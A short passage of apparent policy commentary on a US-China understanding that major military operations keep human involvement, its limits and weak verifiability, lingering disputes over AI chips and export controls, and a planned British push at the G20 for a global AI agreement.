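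Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This could prevent a disastrous mistake, but it requires little of governments that already want to keep control of their armed forces. It would also be very hard to verify, and it leaves both countries free to train any models they like.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the United States and China remained divided over AI chips and export controls. Of their unsettled disputes, this one would matter most to a wider bargain. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement.
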